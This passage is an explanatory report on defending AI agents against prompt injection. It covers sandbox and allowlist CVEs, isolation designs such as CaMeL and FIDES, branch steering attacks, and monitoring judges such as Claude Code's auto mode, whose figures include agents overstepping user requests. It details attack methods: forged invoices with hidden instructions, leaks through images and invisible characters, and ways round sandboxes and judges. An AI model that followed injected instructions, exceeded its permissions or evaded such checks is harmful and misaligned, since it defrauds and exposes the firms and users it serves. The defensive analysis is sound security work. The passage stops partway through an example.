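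Suppliers on the list can still use those six paths. The paper supplier can write to the firm and receive mail from it, so a dishonest employee of the supplier could plant an instruction asking for a competitor's prices. A criminal who took over the supplier's mailbox could do the same. To stop this, the firm would need a rule about which data each recipient may receive, because the list doesn't specify that.

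Links and images can also bypass the list. If an email to an approved colleague contains an image from the attacker's server, with private data in the image's address, the colleague's mail program may request the image when the message opens, sending the data to the attacker. The narrowed mail tool prevents this by sending only plain text and refusing messages that contain links.

The same problem arises if employees talk to the assistant in a chat application. Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a chat so they can show a title and picture. The chat application makes that request, so a limit on the assistant's web tool doesn't apply. An application that posts messages to Slack can turn these previews off. PromptArmor later found the same leak in OpenClaw, an AI agent, when people used it through Telegram.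 The default settings exposed users even if nobody clicked the link.

The inventory also had three paths to an unwanted payment. The narrowed payment tool can't send money to an account that isn't in the firm's records, but an injection could still make the assistant pay a genuine invoice early. None of these limits affects what the assistant tells the employee, who may still pay a forged account by hand.

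### Three limits that failed

A limit outside the model can fail if the software that enforces it is flawed. Public vulnerability records describe three pieces of agent software whose limits failed for different reasons. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of software flaws.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a mode that automatically runs commands on an approved list. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* describes a flaw in versions before 2.3. Some commands built into the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) ran without being on the list and without approval. An injection could use them to change environment variables, settings that other programs read when they run, and so alter what a later approved command did.

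When a firm approves a command, it also relies on everything that determines what the command does. The harness should start each approved command with settings it has fixed itself, and check built-in commands like any others. The office assistant would have the same weakness if it could pay only approved suppliers but could also edit their bank details.

Codex's sandbox is supposed to keep the agent's changes inside the folder where the user started it. The model can choose a working folder for each command. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, a bug in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could make the sandbox allow changes in that folder instead. A misled model could therefore choose a folder outside the user's, then write files there and run commands.

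OpenAI fixed the Codex flaw in version 0.39.0 by basing the file limit on where the user started the session. No part of a limit should come from the model's output, because an attacker may have influenced that output. If the office assistant's harness let the model decide which recipients counted as approved, the approved list would offer no protection. The Codex flaw didn't affect the sandbox's block on network access, so an attacker who got past the file limit couldn't use the same bug to send the files out. This is a good reason to limit file access and network traffic separately.

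MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building agents, checked shell commands against a list of forbidden patterns, but attackers could write a forbidden command in a form the patterns didn't match. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) calls such lists "inherently fragile" because the same shell command can be written in so many ways. It recommends listing the permitted commands instead, isolating the agent and giving it as few privileges as possible.

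A list of permitted commands fails more safely than a list of forbidden ones, because the software refuses any command the list's author didn't think of. But Cursor had a list of permitted commands and it wasn't enough, so isolation is also needed.

The CERT Coordination Center told ModelScope about the MS-Agent flaw (CVE-2026-2256) in January 2026 and had received neither a fix nor a statement when it published its note on 2 March. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), a record from Spain's cyber-security institute, rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, or medium. The Cursor and Codex flaws score 7.2 and 8.6, but on a newer version of the scale, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. For a firm that runs MS-Agent, the account it runs under matters more than the score. An attacker can do whatever that account can do, so the harm would be minor in an empty virtual machine but severe on a server that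 holds the firm's passwords.

### What national agencies recommend

CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May, which it wrote with the NSA and the national cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance was still current in late July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review it.

The agencies advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the office assistant, which reads private mail and makes payments. Many firms will ignore this limit because much of an assistant's value comes from such tasks. They can still use the more detailed recommendations, most of which are ordinary security practice. The guidance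 doesn't measure how much each control reduces losses, and its scenarios are invented, so it doesn't help a firm with a limited budget decide which control to pay for first.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general security standards that many organisations already follow. The Frontier Model Forum considers several of them still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, including the Cybersecurity Framework, the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls and the SP 800-63 digital identity guidelines. It also notes that the Cybersecurity Framework dates from 2014 and wasn't designed for what agents can now do. NIST has asked for information on securing AI agents, and Anthropic responded in March 2026.

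The six agencies also refer firms to NIST's guidance on zero trust, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the firm's network. This approach suits agents because an agent prompted by a stranger's email still sends its requests from inside the network.

The most useful recommendation for firms that want to go beyond low-risk tasks may be to increase an agent's access in stages. The office assistant could begin by finding invoices and preparing payments for someone in accounts to make. The firm could then let it pay small invoices from established suppliers, and withdraw that permission if the tests or payment records showed a problem.

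## Keeping untrusted content from choosing the actions

Limits on tools and credentials reduce what a misled model can do, but a model that has just read a stranger's email still picks its next action within those limits. A developer can prevent this by fixing the actions before the model reads anything from outside, or by having a separate model without tools do the reading. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs of this kind. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can offer reliable protection, so each design deliberately gives up the ability to do some tasks.

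### Six designs

An action selector uses the model only to translate a request into one of a fixed set of actions. The harness runs the action the model chooses and sends the result straight to the user, without showing it to the model. For example, a shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the settings page for passwords or payment details. Because the model never reads the order, an injection hidden in the order can't mislead it.

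In plan-then-execute, the model sees tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of tool calls. If an employee asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the model plans one call that reads the calendar and one that sends him an email. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call, though it can change what the email says. This works only if the harness stores the plan and refuses any call that isn't in it. If the plan is only text in the model's context, an injection may persuade the model to abandon it.

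Map-reduce sends each document to a separate model call that has no dangerous tools and can return only a very limited answer. Suppose the office assistant must find this month's invoices on the shared drive and email them to accounts. A separate model call reads each file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice, and a later step collects the files marked yes and sends the email. An attacker can write a file that is wrongly marked as an invoice, but they could have done that by submitting a fake invoice. The malicious file can't affect how the assistant treats any other file.

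The dual-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalises this. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads outside text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a named slot. The privileged model can use the slot's name in a tool call, for instance as the recipient of an email, but it never receives the contents. The harness, which is ordinary software, fills in the value when it runs the call.

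In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program from the user's request, including any calls to tools or quarantined models, and software then runs it. The program can contain loops and conditions, so it can email each of an employee's regular collaborators even though the model didn't have their names when it wrote the code. CaMeL works this way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it turns the user's command into code in a restricted Python-like language, and a custom interpreter runs the code while tracking where each piece of data came from and enforcing rules about its use. The Forum calls CaMeL's guarantees deterministic because they don't depend on a model detecting an attack.

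Context minimisation protects against the user's own text, which the other designs mostly trust. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to offer a large discount. The chatbot first turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the customer's words from the context, and the model writes its reply using only the query results.

| Design | What untrusted text can still change | What the system can no longer do |
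|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Nothing the model does | Use what it finds to answer a question or choose the next step |
| Plan-then-execute | The values in planned calls | Add a step when a result is unexpected |
| Map-reduce | The answer about that one document | Tasks that need more than a limited answer from each document |
| Dual model | The contents of the slots | Let the planning model react to what a document says |
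| Code-then-execute | Values in the program, and which of its branches runs | Handle a situation the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | The query made from the user's request | Fit the reply to the user's exact words |

A design often prevents more attacks when the model that reads untrusted content can give only a narrow range of answers. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a quarantined model that turns outside documentation into a list of a library's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This leaves little room for an injection, but the agent loses the explanations and worked examples that programmers look for in documentation. The team recommends combining several designs and building agents for particular applications rather than general-purpose ones.

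### One payment through two of the designs

Suppose an employee in accounts asks the office assistant to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier. The firm hasn't yet restricted the payment tool, so it accepts any account and amount. The newest matching message in the mailbox is a forgery containing an invoice with a false account number and a hidden instruction to send the firm's customer list to an outside address.

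With plan-then-execute, the request might go like this:

1. The model sees only the employee's request. It plans a mail search and one payment, and leaves the amount and account number blank.
2. The harness stores the plan and runs the search, which returns the forged email.
3. The model reads the email. If it obeys the hidden instruction and tries to send the customer list, the harness refuses, because the plan contains no outgoing mail.
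4. The model fills in the blanks from the invoice, and the harness pays the attacker.

With the dual-model design, it might go like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It plans to search the mail, have the quarantined model find the amount, look up the supplier's account in the firm's records, and pay.
2. The harness runs the search and gives the forged email to the quarantined model.
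3. The quarantined model returns an amount. The harness checks that it is a number and stores it in a slot. The hidden instruction has no effect, because this model can't send anything.
4. The privileged model asks the harness to pay the amount in one slot to the account in another, and the money goes to the real supplier.

Both designs protect the customer list. The second run also protects the payment, but only because the privileged model took the account number from the firm's records, which the dual-model design does not require. If the privileged model had used the quarantined model to get the account number, the false number would have gone into the slot and the harness would have paid that account. A plan-then-execute system could also protect the payment by including a step that looks up the account in the firm's records. In either design, the forged invoice can still list too high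 an amount.

### False values inside planned calls

These designs provide what security engineers call control-flow integrity, which means an attacker can't change which steps run or in what order. They don't protect the data that moves between the steps, so an attacker can still do as much harm by putting a false value into a planned call as by adding an unplanned one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in their example of an email and calendar assistant. An employee asks it to answer a message with whatever information the sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the message could make the assistant search for extra confidential material and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. The search and the reply are both in the plan. Drafting the reply with a quarantined model wouldn't help, because that model would process the confidential material and the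 attacker's text together.

An attack can also succeed with only a few harmless-looking tools. In another of the team's examples, an assistant that tidies a user's files commits to using only the commands for finding and moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that plans to find a company's latest report on the web and email a summary to the chief executive. Someone who controls the web page can put a phishing message in the report, and the agent will deliver it while following its plan correctly. The paper recommends giving the agent only the tool its current step needs, but this can't stop the agent from emailing the false text, because that step needs the email tool.

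To stop false values, software needs labels that record where each value came from and data-flow rules that limit which sources may supply it, in addition to a plan.

### When a fixed plan fails

Xiang and colleagues object to fixed plans for a different reason. In the position paper that criticised existing benchmarks, they argue that a general-purpose agent has to change its plan as it works because conditions change.

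Their simplest example involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing system and plot the trend. The agent plans to request the data through a web interface that the billing company has since replaced with a newer one, so the server returns a standard error code meaning that the interface is gone. A useful agent would look up the new documentation, switch to the new interface and adjust how it reads the results, but an agent that must stick to its plan can only repeat the failed request.

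Debugging is harder still. An agent asked to fix a program's failing tests can plan to run the tests, read the error log and correct the code, but this plan leaves almost all of the correction unspecified. The log may point to a loop that runs once too often, or to two processes that interfere with each other. After each correction the agent has to run the tests again, and what fails next depends on what it just changed.

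Permissions are also hard to set in advance. If a service crashes only when customers are using it, the evidence may be in a log on the live server that nobody thought to let the agent read. The agent can't tell which other files it needs until it has read that log. A list of permissions written at the start would either omit those files or grant far too much access.

The AgentDyn benchmark, in which every task requires a change of plan, gives some measure of how much these defences limit an agent's ability to complete tasks. CaMeL again completed no tasks when Li and colleagues ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares CaMeL with three other defences that restrict what the agent may do.

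| Defence | What can change during the task | Normal tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | Nothing, since it picks the permitted tools at the start | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | Nothing, since it writes the program at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Permissions for tools | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | The plan, if a model approves | 36.7% | 1.1% |

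Tool Filter removes tools that look unnecessary for the user's request, but in these tasks the agent usually needs one of them later. Progent can update its permissions, but it makes mistakes when there are many tools, and over a long task the mistakes add up until it has blocked nearly everything useful. DRIFT did best, which suggests that allowing changes recovers much of the lost usefulness. Its success against attacks is less informative, because the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks that weren't written to fool DRIFT's judge. Some of the benchmark's developers also built DRIFT.

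Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of an email and calendar assistant. They think the choice and order of its actions will very rarely need to depend on untrusted data, so a sufficiently flexible plan would barely limit the assistant in most uses. The two groups disagree less than it appears because they have different agents in mind. Xiang and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose agents with full autonomy and exclude agents that follow a predefined workflow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think nobody can yet secure general-purpose agents, so they recommend prioritizing agents built for one application.

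The office assistant is closer to an agent built for one application. Most invoices arrive by email, match an order and go to an account on record, so one plan covers them. If a supplier starts publishing its invoices on a website, the plan fails and the assistant can return the task to the employee, who loses a few minutes. A firm can reasonably accept a fixed plan that occasionally fails for routine work like this, whereas a coding agent that gave up at every unexpected error would be useless.

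### Plans with branches

A developer might keep the plan fixed but have it cover more possibilities. The agent in the billing example could plan to use the data if the request succeeds and to look for new documentation if it fails. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this can go with agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents seem like the worst case for a fixed plan because they normally look at the screen before every click.

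In one system, a planning model with no access to the screen writes a single program with branches for every situation it predicts. When the program runs, a second model processes the screen and answers narrow questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where a button is. Another model call compares the answer with the prediction in the plan and returns true or false, and the program follows the matching branch.

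The plans are long, averaging 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of leading models' normal performance, while some small open models did up to 19% better with it than without. Foerster and colleagues also report scores that count a task as completed if any of several attempts succeeds, a benefit that a user who runs the agent once wouldn't get.

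Keeping half the performance is much better than CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn, and it shows that planning ahead can work in more settings than one might expect. But the problems that come up on a screen, such as cookie notices and failed clicks, are predictable enough that the team could write ways of handling them into the planner's instructions. A failing test can have countless causes, and Xiang and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every relevant error in advance for work like debugging.

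Branches also allow a new attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the program, but can make the screen look as if a different branch applies. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already says to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

They tried two checks against this. One compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other uses an independent model to check whether the click makes sense. They then built an attack to exploit the weaknesses of each. Tool design matters because a rule can restrict who receives a payment, but a click at a point on the screen could do anything. They conclude that any defence against false data in such agents will only work some of the time.

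*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which it calls data-flow integrity. Untrusted data must not influence which approved branch runs or set any value in an action that matters for security. The plan-then-execute example would violate this standard because the forged invoice set the account number. A genuine invoice that set the amount would also violate it, unless a trusted source, such as the purchase order, confirmed the amount.

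### When outside text can change the plan

If an agent may revise its plan after reading a result, whoever wrote the result can influence the revision. Xiang and colleagues call this a "security paradox". For example, a criminal could send the same notice about the retired billing interface, but with the address of a fake replacement. Similarly, a message saying that the supplier's invoices have moved to a new website could be the start of a fraud, or it could be true, in which case the office assistant would need to act on it.

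Fixed rules can catch some bad changes. Software can easily stop the agent from writing outside its own folder or contacting a site that isn't on a list, but it can't easily tell whether a new billing interface serves the user's request or adds a risky source of data, since that depends on what the request means. Xiang and colleagues therefore think a language model has to make some of these decisions. However, an injection can mislead that model as well as the agent. Xiang and colleagues make this criticism of other defences. Progent passes unrestricted results to the model that updates its permissions, and AgentArmor has a model trace data flows by reading the raw text.

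Their answer is to restrict what the judge sees and what it may decide. In the billing example, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model writes a plan and a set of rules for the task, and a separate approver checks both.
2. An executor model proposes each tool call, and an enforcer allows or blocks it under the rules.
3. The request to the old interface fails. The planning model proposes a change in a fixed format, which replaces the old interface with the new one and updates the code that reads the results.
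4. The approver receives the task, a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change. It never sees the error page or the documentation.
5. The approver accepts or rejects the change. If it accepts, the agent continues with the new plan.

An attacker can no longer address the approver directly. Researchers could also train a model for this one narrow judgement, which should be easier than training it to resist manipulation by any text in any task. Xiang and colleagues accept that this gives no formal guarantee. They compare the agent to a human assistant, who may fall for a good phishing email but wouldn't obey instructions in an unrelated social media post. They want attacks to require a lot of effort to succeed.

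Some of the attacker's text may still reach the judge. A proposed change can contain a web address, the name of a software package or the body of an email, any of which may come from a page the attacker wrote. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a defence in which a second model checks calls that depart from an isolated planner's plan. The paper concedes that text inside a call's values could in theory deceive the second model. It argues that this would be difficult because the attacker must first get the agent to copy a complicated instruction exactly, and a field for a date or an amount would reject it. This argument is reassuring for payments but less so for email, because the body of an email can hold any text.

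A judge can also lack the facts to assess an honest proposal. For example, installing a package may look like a sensible way to fix a bug even if the package is malicious. Xiang and colleagues treat such cases as ambiguous and leave them to the user or to company policy.

### Stating instructions before following them

Xiang and colleagues make two more specific proposals. The first separates recognising an instruction from deciding whether to follow it. After reading a document, the model has to repeat every instruction it intends to act on. Software then looks for the words of each instruction in the user's request and in the outside text to find out where it came from. The deployer can choose among three ways of handling instructions that came from outside:

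- The system blocks all of them.
- The system asks the user before following one.
- The system decides mostly by itself. Before opening a source, the agent predicts whether it should contain instructions. A software library's "get started" page should, whereas a page of product reviews shouldn't, so the system rejects anything that looks like an instruction in the reviews. Where instructions are plausible, the agent adds each one to a structured list of tasks, and a judge sees only that list and the proposed addition.

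They expect it to be easier to train a model to report the instructions it means to follow than to train it to ignore every malicious one. An attacker could tell the model to keep quiet, as the EchoLeak email did. They reply that an order to keep quiet is itself an instruction, so the model should report that too. This depends on the model reporting faithfully under attack, which is what the training is supposed to teach it. Searching for matching words could also fail if the model paraphrases the instruction.

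A model trained to ignore injections may ignore the one in a forged email but still use the email's account number. Separating the two steps also means that the system can discard the whole email once it detects a malicious instruction. However, this method does not flag a forged invoice that contains a false account number and no instruction.

### Writing a check for each step

The second proposal uses a model to write a small program that checks a result before the agent uses it. In Xiang and colleagues' example, a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its investor page. The model writes a check that takes the figure only from the revenue cell of that quarter's table, accepts only digits, commas and full stops, and records the figure's location on the page. Ordinary software runs the check on a structured copy of the page and rejects anything that doesn't fit, so an injection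 in a paragraph beside the table never reaches the agent.

This resembles the parser by Yu, Cheng and Liu, which also specifies the expected data before a tool runs. But here a program extracts the data, whereas their parser uses a language model, which can be misled during extraction. The program needs to know the page's layout, and a model that reads the page to learn the layout is exposed to the injection again. The approach therefore suits sources with a stable format. For the office assistant, a check could require that an invoice number have the supplier's usual form and match an open order.

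The position paper reports no experiments that test either proposal as part of the full system, so it gives no figures for how often the approver would accept a malicious change or reject a necessary one.

### Restricted judges in use

Two companies have put part of this idea into products, with judges that assess single actions rather than changes to a plan. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one for Google's Gemini-based browser agent. The agent's planning model reads web pages, so it remains open to injection. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of each proposed action, without any unfiltered web content, and blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal. The planning model then tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Google drew partly on the dual-model design and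 CaMeL. Parker gives no figures for how well the critic works.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a similar judge in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the results of those calls, where injections would arrive, and the agent's own comments, which a misled agent could use to argue for a dangerous action. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to an outside site, the judge sees the agent's attempt to post them but not the file. Showing the judge more text made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls made it miss fewer of them, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

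In Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped without any attacker. The last figure is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

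The company later worked with Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because the judge received more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Software can look up such facts and give them to the judge without showing it any untrusted text.

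Anthropic also commissioned a test of indirect injection in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using auto mode. The test provides little evidence about how well the judge works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without auto mode. At that rate, fewer than one in 720 attempts would be expected to succeed even without the judge.

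Anthropic accepts a drawback of hiding the tool results from the judge. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. The office assistant would have the same problem with the forged invoice. The judge would see an employee's request to pay the paper supplier and a call that pays an account ending in 4471, but not that the number came from a stranger's email.

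## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Claude Code's judge can't determine where an account number came from, but ordinary software can track it. The software attaches labels to each piece of data when a tool reads it, carries the labels as the agent works, and checks them before each tool call. Computer scientists call this information-flow control. Dorothy Denning published a model of it for conventional programs in 1976.

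### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether data can be trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, and the simplest confidentiality labels are "public" and "secret". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) also uses confidentiality labels that list everyone allowed to read the data.

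When an agent combines data from two sources, the result takes the stricter label. The symbol for combining labels is ⊔, pronounced "join":

T ⊔ U = U

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

So a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary. If each piece of data has an integrity label i and a set of readers R, the full rule is

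(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the office's AI assistant to compare the paper supplier's latest email with the contract on the shared drive. The clerk's manager is also allowed to read the contract.

| Text in the context | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | T | Everyone |
| Contract | T | Clerk, manager |
| Supplier's email | U | Clerk, supplier |
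| All three combined | U | Clerk |

The software can't tell which passages influenced the model's output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Everything the model writes after reading the email therefore gets the label in the last row, even a call that has nothing to do with the email. The whole context stays untrusted as long as it contains the email.

This is often stricter than necessary. Costa and colleagues mention earlier research on searching for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar response, then regenerating the response from those messages alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label.

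### Two rules for tool calls

Labels prevent harm only if software uses them to block calls. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- **Trusted action.** An agent may make a consequential call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. If ℓ₀ is the label of the decision and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments, the integrity part of ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ must be T.
- **Permitted flow.** An agent may send data d to a set of recipients R only if all of them may read it, or R ⊆ readers(d).

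Once the office assistant has read the supplier's email, the trusted-action rule blocks any payment. The permitted-flow rule stops the assistant from sending its comparison to the supplier, who isn't allowed to read the contract. It also stops the clerk from sending the comparison to the manager, because the manager wasn't a recipient of the supplier's email, and the clerk would find this unreasonable. The rule relies on a label taken from the email's address lines, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that people may have shared a message more widely than its addresses show.

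The permitted-flow rule limits what a prompt injection can leak, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself. The trusted-action rule alone would let the assistant send private data to anyone if it decided to do so before reading anything untrusted, on the assumption that such a decision reflects what the user wanted.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues required an agent to satisfy only one of the two rules to send most messages. A stranger's email could therefore make the agent send a message, as long as the recipients were allowed to read its contents. The tested version of the permitted-flow rule also rejected messages with untrusted links.

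### How FIDES hides untrusted text

An agent that follows these rules may be unable to do much after reading its first email. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. It extends the dual-model design, in which the planner handles named slots and a quarantined model reads their contents.

FIDES hides a value in a slot, called a variable, only if showing the value would make the context's label stricter. A mail search might show the planner the date of each message but replace the subject and body with variables. The planner may open a variable if it can't continue without reading the value. The context then takes on that variable's label, and later tool calls must satisfy the rules under that label.

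The planner can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer, for example to yes or no. FIDES can include that form in the label, since a yes or no can carry much less of an attacker's text than a sentence can. A firm's policy could then accept an untrusted yes or no but reject an untrusted sentence.

Suppose the clerk tells the office assistant to pay this month's invoice if the paper supplier has sent it, and the payment tool takes only an invoice number. FIDES could handle the request like this:

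1. The planner searches the mail. FIDES puts the body of the supplier's message in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the message contains this month's invoice, and allows only yes or no.
3. The planner opens the answer. The context now contains one untrusted bit, which the firm's policy accepts.
4. The quarantined model extracts the invoice number into another variable.
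5. The planner calls the payment tool with that variable. The policy checks the decision to pay, and whether an untrusted invoice number is acceptable.

A hostile email can make the answer in step 2 wrong or change the number in step 4, but it can't add a call that sends out the customer list.

### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with one of the benchmark's standard attacks, using GPT-4o. An agent with no defence carried out 152 injections. FIDES carried out 21 when it hid data but had its rules off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo counted three successes in that last test, but the team checked them by hand and rejected them.

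The team rejected some results because AgentDojo had counted calls that the rules had blocked. In other cases the rules allowed the action, such as adding a calendar event with no other participants. A third group involved no tool call, only an answer that repeated the attacker's recommendation of a place to visit, which FIDES isn't designed to prevent.

The security makes agents much less useful. The table shows the share of normal tasks completed by agents running on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

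| Environment | No defence | Labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Average completion across the four environments fell from 84% to 44% when the agent only tracked labels and applied the rules. Hiding data in variables raised it to 61%. Some of the remaining loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures occurred because the model confused variables or made unnecessary calls. FIDES averaged 50% with GPT-4o, so newer models might well do better than o1.

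The result of zero successful attacks depends on two choices that would be harder to make in a real firm. The team labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a firm has no list of where attacks will appear. The team also treated a transaction's amount as trusted, although an outsider who sends a payment chooses its amount. In one banking task, the rules therefore allowed the agent to respond to a suspiciously large transaction by changing the user's password.

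The rule for payments was also weaker than the trusted-action rule above. It checked the decision to pay but not the labels of the arguments, so it would have allowed a planned payment to an account number taken from a forged invoice. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule, and Costa and colleagues give the example of requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. The attack they used was meant to make the agent call extra tools, so it didn't test whether FIDES protects the values in a call the user wanted.

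### Planning with the rules in mind

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to systems such as FIDES. Many commercial agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. The comparison therefore assumes unlimited human help for an undefended agent and none for FIDES.

They propose counting the help. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of tool calls that break a rule and so need a person's approval. The completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

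TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (number of tasks)

TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone. The sum of v(τ) over all completed tasks gives the total amount of approval work.

FIDES doesn't give its planner the rules, so the planner may open a variable early and then be unable to make a call it needs. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planner the label of its context and the rule for each tool. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

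PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted. Suppose an email lists ten jobs, each requiring a consequential call. The user would have to approve all ten calls if the agent opened the email without endorsement, but endorsing the email first lets the agent make them without asking again. When no consequential calls will follow, the agent can open the text without asking the user to endorse it.

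On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA's completion rate without approvals was up to 9% higher than FIDES's, and it reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, another agent security benchmark, but WASP has no tasks in which the agent must read outside data to choose its actions. Even a simple agent with labels completed as many AgentDojo tasks as one without them, and it reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5.

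The approval total has to be read alongside the completion rate because it covers only completed tasks, so an agent that fails more often can appear to need less help. Kolluri and colleagues also measured approvals without any attacks and assumed that the user would grant them. Endorsement is riskier under attack, because a clerk who endorses an email without noticing a hidden line makes that line trusted too, and the agent may then act on it without asking. If the clerk instead had to give ten separate approvals, they would have a chance to notice an eleventh request.

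### A rule about the wrong value

Rules can also fail when all the labels are correct. In a payment example from Xiang and colleagues, a rule about where the payee details came from can block a legitimate invoice and still allow an inflated amount.

The office assistant would have this problem if the firm required every account number to come from its supplier records. A new supplier's first invoice would fail because the account number appears only in an email. Someone who controls the paper supplier's mailbox could send an invoice for ten times the usual amount, and it would pass because the account is on record. Requiring the amount to come from a trusted source as well would stop the inflated invoice, but it would also stop every honest one, since honest amounts arrive by email too.

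A better rule would check the amount against the purchase order, as the narrowed payment tool does, but writing it requires someone who understands how the firm buys paper. Labels only record where a number came from, so the firm still has to decide what makes it correct.

Once the firm has chosen a rule, a programming language can enforce it. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this in ELBA with an agent that writes bibliographies and may include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent works by writing small programs. The function that adds an entry to the file accepts only values of a "trusted" type, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create such values. If the model invents an entry and tries to save it, the program fails an automatic check before it runs. ELBA then returns the error to the model, which tries again.

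In the same way, the firm could write a payment function that accepts an account number only if it came from the supplier lookup, and an amount only if another function has matched it to an order. The model could still sort and compare invoices freely, and the same restrictions would apply to any agents it started. The check would not detect an incorrect supplier record or show whether the model had picked the right invoice.

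### Leaks through decisions

An agent can reveal a secret without sending any secret text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which an agent with CaMeL-style labels sends only a 1 or a 0, and the recipient still learns something private.

Suppose the clerk asks the office assistant to read the paper supplier's latest offer along with the firm's private negotiating notes, and to reply "yes" or "no" to a meeting. With a dual-model design, the leak would happen like this:

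1. The plan has the quarantined model read both texts and answer yes or no.
2. The plan has two branches. One sends the word "yes" and the other sends "no".
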